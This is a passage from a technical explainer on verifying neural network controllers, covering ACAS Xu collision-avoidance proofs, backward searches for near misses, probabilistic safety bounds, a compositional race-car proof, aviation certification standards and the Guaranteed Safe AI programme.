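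One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and flying toward the aircraft, and both aircraft are fast. The solver took just under eight hours to prove this for all 42 networks tested.

A second property states that the network advises a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The solver proved this for the only network the property applies to, which handles aircraft at the same altitude.

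Neither property implies that the aircraft will stay apart. In the first, they approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by less than 30 feet in that time. If both are at the same altitude, they pass within 200 feet whatever the network advises. A near miss is usually defined as anything under 500 feet. In the second property, "near" means 250 to 400 feet, so the near miss has already happened.

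The other properties have the same limitation, because each constrains a single output for a given range of inputs. None covers how the aircraft moves in response or what the network advises a second later. Katz and colleagues proposed combining their technique with an analysis of the aircraft's motion to check whether following the advice avoids collisions.

The solver also found failures. For some inputs, one network gave different advice when it should have advised either "clear of conflict" or a continued weak left turn. Simulations had already shown this disagreement with the table, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers judged that behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The solver ran out of time before determining whether a third property held.

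*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still cites the ACAS Xu proofs as a sign that the technique could verify real-world networks. The proofs support that conclusion, but a verified network can be part of an unsafe loop.

### Working backward from a near miss

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion. They made assumptions that favour the system:

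- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The aircraft's own speed is constant, and it follows each advisory exactly and at once.
- The sensors have no errors.

A system that fails under these assumptions has no excuse in pilot delay or sensor noise.

They start from the near misses and work backward. In the two-neuron loop, with unsafe states from 1.2 upward, the state one step before 1.2 is 1.18 and the state before that is 1.165. Further steps back approach 1 but never reach it, so no start between 0 and 1 leads to an unsafe state. For the aircraft, the procedure is:

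1. Divide all near misses into small cells of position, speed and heading.
2. For each cell and each possible last advisory, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks on each grid point. Discard the points where the networks would have given different advice.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, the near misses in that cell cannot happen. If the distance exceeds 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), the aircraft began out of range, and the path is a complete encounter that ends in a near miss.
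5. Replay that encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If it turns out to be safe, use a finer grid and search again.

This procedure runs the networks without needing to bound their outputs, so it works for any architecture. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, it usually found a real near miss in under a minute on a large server.

| Aircraft's own speed | Intruder's speed | Closest computed distance | What happened |
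|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 309 ft | The aircraft turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but was too slow |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 254 ft | The advised turns took the aircraft into the intruder's path |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 477 ft | The aircraft kept turning right for the last few seconds |

The second encounter is the most troubling. The intruder starts 61,462 feet away, behind the aircraft and to its left. For seven seconds the networks advise "clear of conflict". They then advise a weak right turn and keep the aircraft turning right for almost a minute, until the two are 254 feet apart. If the aircraft had flown straight, the intruder would have passed about 4,300 feet away.

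This encounter never enters the input range of any of the ten properties in *Reluplex*, so the near miss would still have happened even if every network had satisfied all ten.

In a fourth encounter, the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second. Shortly before the near miss, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder crosses directly behind the aircraft, and its measured direction, one of the network's inputs, jumps from one end of its range to the other (−180 to 180 degrees), although the physical situation has hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the switch.

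### What simulation and narrower proofs would have found

Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran the same number from random starts under their own assumptions, and repeated this a hundred times. With both aircraft at the same altitude, batches of 1.5 million averaged 17 near misses. With changing altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches had none. In 150 million same-altitude runs, no near miss involved an aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one with an aircraft flying at 882 feet per second.

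These figures also suggest that the failures are rare. Many involve a very slow aircraft and an intruder flying at close to the speed of sound. But all occur at speeds the system was designed to handle, and an average over random encounters can look good even if the system itself causes some collisions. The analysis covers only the networks, so it doesn't show whether the failures originated in them or were already in the table.

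The same method proved safety under some narrower conditions. With the aircraft's speed fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, the proof took about a minute. For an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and all intruder speeds, it took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. These proofs apply to a controller that rounds its inputs to the grid before running the networks. An engineer could add this rounding step, but the proofs don't cover the original networks, which read unrounded values. The method also checks the distance only once per second.

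### Advice to climb or descend

ACAS X also has a vertical version, which advises pilots to climb or descend. Researchers have trained networks to imitate its logic, one for each previous advisory. Teuber and colleagues used VerSAILLE to check whether networks of this kind stay inside a control envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe in differential dynamic logic.

Like *Reluplex*, this check examines one network output at a time, and Teuber and colleagues stress that such checks alone cannot justify the safety of a loop. The envelope's condition, however, comes from a proof that advice satisfying it keeps the aircraft apart. The ten ACAS Xu properties had no such proof, and a person chose each one because it seemed sensible. Local properties can therefore ensure that a loop is safe if someone has proved that they do.

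The table gives the results for intruders in level flight, for relative heights up to 8,000 feet and 6 to 40 seconds before the aircraft come close horizontally.

| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe for unlimited time | 0 |
| Do not descend | safe for unlimited time | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 |
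| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 |

In each region, some of the network's advice falls outside the envelope. The regions differ in size, so their number does not measure the risk. In one example, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advises a descent, and a near miss follows six seconds later.

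The two positive results are narrower than "safe for unlimited time" suggests. Like the proof of the envelope, they exclude "clear of conflict" advisories. When the intruder was also climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples for both networks. If the advice changes from "do not climb" to "descend", the next advisory comes from a different network, which has unsafe regions. However, the check covers every state in the envelope's invariant, including some that an encounter may never reach, whereas Bak and Tran traced each near miss back to its beginning.

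### Bounding the risk instead of excluding it

No advice can prevent every collision if the intruder can manoeuvre freely. A yes-or-no analysis that allows for all manoeuvres would therefore classify almost any system as unsafe, however unlikely the dangerous manoeuvres are. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead bounds the probability of a near miss. It analyses smaller networks that give vertical advice, from an open-source system loosely modelled on ACAS X.

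Each second, the intruder in the model accelerates upward, accelerates downward or keeps its vertical speed, with equal probability. The aircraft responds to each advisory one second late, and after an advisory to climb or descend, it has a 20 per cent chance of accelerating in the wrong direction.

The method divides the possible states into cells. For each cell c, a verifier finds the set A(c) of all advisories that the network could give somewhere in the cell. The bound on the probability of a near miss is then

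P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ pᵢ · max P(c′),

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th random outcome, and the second maximum runs over all cells c′ that this outcome could lead to. Cells that contain a near miss have P = 1. Suppose an advisory has three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst cells they can lead to have bounds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.1. The bound for that advisory is 0.01 + 0.003 + 0.02 = 0.033.

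Large cells make the result useless because the method assumes the worst case at every step. In a simplified test with the intruder descending at a fixed initial rate, the first bound was 1. Splitting the cells where the bounds varied most lowered it to 0.027, using 12 million cells.

The analysis of the full model took about ten days and proved that the probability of a near miss is below 0.0605 from every state 40 seconds before the aircraft come close. When both begin in level flight and the previous advice was "clear of conflict", the bound is 0.0473. These are upper limits for the worst starting cell, not estimates for a typical encounter or flight. They also depend on the random model, so they don't apply to an intruder that deliberately follows the aircraft.

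Even a loose bound can expose a mistake. Early in the project, Sydney Katz and colleagues found an error through the analysis, in the bounds used to generate the networks' policy, and thought they might otherwise have missed it.

### Verifying a loop in parts

The aircraft networks existed before anyone analysed the loop. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) instead planned the proof before training, for a simulated race car. The car measures its distance to the walls with 21 laser beams. A track can be any sequence of five kinds of segment: straights, left turns, right turns, sharp left turns and sharp right turns.

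A single network trained on one complete track never managed a full lap. They therefore trained separate controllers for ordinary and sharp turns, mirrored them for left turns, and used the ordinary one on straights. Additional networks predict which segment the car is in. The proof has two parts:

- From every state in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall.
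- Every exit region leads into the entry region of whatever segment comes next.

Together, these conditions cover tracks of any length. The segment predictions are sometimes wrong, but the proof doesn't require them to be correct. The first condition concerns the complete controller, so the proof covers any wrong prediction and the actions that follow from it.

Ivanov and colleagues checked the first condition with the reachability tool Verisig. For each kind of turn, they divided the entry region into 1,000 pieces, each of which took between 6 and 12 hours on average. The four kinds of turn took about 36,500 hours of computation in total, spread over an 80-core machine. For straights, which can be any length above a minimum, they proved that the car keeps returning to a small set of states as it moves forward.

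The guarantee covers a narrow range of positions, headings and speeds. The computed entry region is 8 centimetres wide on a track 1.5 metres wide, with headings that span about a third of a degree and a speed of exactly 2.4 metres per second. The regions used in the proof were only slightly larger.

Training provided no guarantees. When no suitable entry and exit regions existed for the trained controllers, or Verisig could not complete the proof, Ivanov and colleagues changed the reward or the initial regions and trained again. They needed three or four attempts in all. The final reward keeps the car near the middle of the track after ordinary turns, because a car that leaves one turn safely but too close to a wall would enter the next segment outside the region covered by the proof.

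## The argument for an independent check, and the objections

Ivanov and colleagues planned their race-car proof before they trained the networks, and many of the other methods also end with a verified controller. An engineer with such a proof may well ask why anyone should check the finished system again.

### The argument

1. A synthesis guarantee is conditional. It holds if the plant model, the specification, the region, the arithmetic and the checking code are all correct. Yin and colleagues write the result as Σ_C ⊨ φ, which means that the model Σ under controller C satisfies the specification φ. The physical machine does not appear in this formula.
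2. The training program and its built-in verifier usually read the same equations, limits and region. One mistake there can produce a bad controller together with a proof that the controller is good.
3. Engineers may compress, convert or retrain the network after the proof, so the deployed system may differ from the proved one.
4. The finished system therefore needs its own check, which should rely on as few of the original assumptions as possible.

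Suppose someone enters the two-neuron plant's actuator limit as 1.5 instead of 1. The program trains u = clamp(−3x, −1.5, 1.5) and proves that |x| ≤ 1.2 is forward invariant. In the model, a state at 1.2 moves to 1.32 − 0.15 = 1.17. The real actuator stops at 1, so the state moves to 1.22 and keeps growing.

The value of a second check depends on how much it shares with the first. Suppose the built-in verifier misses 1 in 100 faulty controllers, and a second check misses 1 in 20. If the misses are independent, only 1 in 2,000 faulty controllers gets past both. But if half of the first verifier's misses come from errors in a file that both checks read, about 1 in 190 gets through. Even a perfect second solver would improve this only to 1 in 200, so giving the second check separate inputs helps more than giving it a better solver.

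### Whether a second proof is redundant

Supporters of correct-by-construction synthesis say one benefit is that nobody has to examine the controller by hand. They are right if the proof is valid and covers exactly the program that will run, and in that case a second proof of the same statement adds nothing.

However, the engineer has the output of a large program that may contain mistakes. In the aircraft proof by Wu and colleagues, for example, the code skipped nearly half the box. The remedy is to check the existing proof and that it covers the region, which doesn't require searching for a new proof.

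In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann expects neural certificates to take far less work to check than to find. The opposite can be true for neural controllers. Yang and colleagues' controller for a quadrotor with lidar took about 70 times as long to verify as to train. Replaying a branch-and-bound proof may also be slow, because it means going through every box.

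An independent check also reduces how much engineers have to trust the training software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applies this principle to AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need formal approval, called qualification, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on the outputs in a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool should be qualified. By the same reasoning, engineers who verify the finished controller separately don't have to show that the training software is free of errors.

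### Whether a second check repeats the first one's errors

A second verifier that uses the same equations will repeat any error in them. A different solver given the file with the limit of 1.5 would confirm the false result. But an engineer who wrote a new model from the actuator's data sheet would find the failure in one step.

What a check can find therefore depends on what it takes for granted:

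| Check after synthesis | What it takes for granted | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the proof in a small checker | Model, region and specification | Mistakes in the solver |
| New proof from a separately written model | Anything both models have in common | Wrong limits, skipped states |
| Verification of the program that will run | Plant model and specification | Effects of compression, conversion or retraining |
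| Targeted search for failures in simulation | The simulator | Failures in systems too large for a proof |
| Trials on the machine | That the trials resemble later use | Errors in the plant model |
| Monitoring in operation | Working sensors and enough time to react | Wear and new conditions |

Separately written models can still share a mistake. Two engineers who learned from the same textbook might both leave out dry friction. If their models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The objection therefore applies to every check that uses only equations. Only measurements and trials on the machine can answer it, and they cover only the conditions tested.

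A new analysis of a simple model can still be worthwhile if it examines a different property. Bak and Tran used a highly idealised model of flight, but they found the ACAS Xu near misses because they analysed whole encounters instead of single outputs.

### Whether the effort is better spent elsewhere

Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, think it is unrealistic to expect anyone ever to verify all parts of an autonomous system. They consider this far harder than proving that a microprocessor with billions of transistors meets every desirable specification. People are unlikely to write down all the specifications, and the computation typically grows exponentially with the size of the system. Xiang and colleagues see more promise in monitoring during operation and in safety architectures, such as a simple backup controller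 that can take over.

For whole systems, this judgement still looks right, given the small networks and unsolved benchmarks in the 2026 competition for complete loops.

But testing has limits too. For failures that could destroy an airliner, regulators aim for fewer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this in flight tests with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, the equivalent of 10,000 aircraft flying non-stop for 34 years. Simulation can be faster, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulator is.

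Proofs are most useful against rare failures, but they are feasible only for small components, such as the backup controller in a safety filter. So the architectures that Xiang and colleagues favour still need verification after synthesis, but only for a smaller part of the system.

When proving a system safe is not feasible, a targeted search can find failures that random tests miss, as Bak and Tran's backward search did. But unless the search is exhaustive, finding no failures does not prove the system is safe.

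### Whether the specification says what people want

Verification cannot show whether the specification is right. Engineers use hazard analysis for that, starting from possible harm. For each function of the system, they ask what would happen if it stopped, acted when it shouldn't, or acted too late or too strongly. They rate the severity of each outcome, trace its possible causes and write requirements to prevent it.

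The safety property for adaptive cruise control, gap > 0, requires only that the car never hits the one in front. A controller that always brakes at full force satisfies it. Suppose it does this on a motorway with another car 20 metres behind, both travelling at 30 metres per second. If the driver behind takes one second to react, that car travels 30 metres before it starts to slow, so the two collide even if they brake equally hard. A controller that never moves the car also satisfies the property, even if the car is standing on a railway crossing.

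A verifier would correctly report both controllers as safe with respect to gap > 0. A hazard analysis should show that the requirements leave out traffic from behind and places where stopping is dangerous.

Requiring the car to eventually reach a destination rules out the stationary car but allows any delay. Yin and colleagues describe logics that can set time limits, such as requiring a task to be complete between 4 and 5 time units from now. They also give an example of a requirement that no condition on individual trajectories can express, which is that a robot always has an exit path to a safe region, whether or not it uses that path. An engineer whose tool accepts only conditions on trajectories would have to prove a different property.

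An easy way to test the specification is to apply it to controllers that nobody would want, such as one that does nothing or one that always brakes. If any of them passes, the specification is missing a requirement. The test can't show that the list of requirements is complete.

### What aviation requires

DO-178C, the 2011 standard for airborne software, already requires independent verification. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept the standard. It assigns software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. For 30 of the 71 objectives at level A and 5 of the 62 at level C, someone other than the developer of an item must verify it, or a tool must do an equivalent check. However, the developer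 and the verifier can still rely on the same wrong model.

A supplement, DO-333, allows formal proofs to replace some reviews and tests. Developers must justify that the proof method is sound, and state and justify its assumptions. They must still run some tests on the target computer.

Neural networks fit this system badly. DO-178C uses the share of code that tests exercise as a measure of how thorough they are. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage of a network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Regulators and industry are therefore writing new documents:

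| Document | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance on machine learning that assists or works with people | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation | Draft, comments closed in August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | EASA's first proposed AI rules | Comments closed in March 2026 |
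| ARP6983/ED-324 | Joint industry standard for machine learning | Draft, publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

EASA's 2024 Concept Paper calls for verification at several stages. Developers first test the trained model against its requirements, including its stability across the full range of operating conditions. If a failure leads them to retrain the model, they may need new test data, because the old data may no longer be independent. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), a study that contributed to this approach, includes a separate step for independent verification of data and learning.

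The next checks concern the program that will run. Developers must show that conversion and optimisation have preserved the model's required properties, which EASA expects to need special techniques such as formal methods. They then repeat the tests of performance, stability and robustness on the converted model, and check it against its requirements again after integration. If they later move an approved model to a different computer, most of the evidence about training still applies, but they must meet all the implementation objectives again.

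The Concept Paper describes formal methods as a promising way to assess robustness, but so far limited to local evaluations. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, which EASA carried out with Collins Aerospace, applied them to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. The project is useful evidence about verifying a network by itself, but this network supports maintenance on the ground and doesn't control an aircraft.

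In Proposed Issue 03, EASA (2026) extended the guidance to reinforcement learning, which is used to train many neural controllers. The proposed rules in NPA 2025-07 set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

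The draft industry standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), is narrower. Its first issue covers only supervised learning, with models that do not change in service, up to level C. A hazard assessment must come first, and developers cannot use the standard if the assessment assigns a higher level. A neural controller whose failure alone could crash an aircraft therefore falls outside it. The committee received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot, and publication has slipped from June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a study, planned for June 2027, of what the standard would need to cover reinforcement learning.

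Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that, under the draft, checking individual software or hardware items cannot show whether the implemented model matches the trained one, so engineers have to assess this after integration. The FAA is concerned that the draft still emphasizes the development process more than the deployed system. The FAA expects applicants to provide specific evidence that the deployed system meets its requirements. This is close to the argument for verifying a controller after synthesis, although the evidence can be statistical rather than a proof about the closed loop.

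### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends the combination of model, specification and verifier from control systems to AI in general. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the two-neuron loop, the plant's equation is the world model, the condition |x| ≤ 0.9 is the specification, and the interval proof is the verifier's output.

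The main criticism concerns the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are out of reach, because proofs apply to symbolic models that only roughly match that world. This is the problem of model error on a larger scale. Engineers can measure an actuator's strength, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how millions of people will respond to an AI system's advice.

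One response is to include the uncertainty in the model. Ammann wants modelling languages that can represent both known probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. A specification could then limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. But as in the two-neuron loop, the more uncertainty the model includes, the less anyone can prove, and the real world may still fall outside the stated range.

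The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally led. The programme's first plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in critical applications. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies it.

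In November 2025, Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that the programme had cancelled the selection of a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were improving faster than expected. Dalrymple thought these models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million reserved for this work to tools for modelling and proof.

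Ammann, now the programme's director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. Neural controllers remain in its scope, and its planned tools cover barrier functions and reach-avoid supermartingales.

Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. A regulator or customer who receives a proof will also need good reason to believe that it applies to the system they are about to use.
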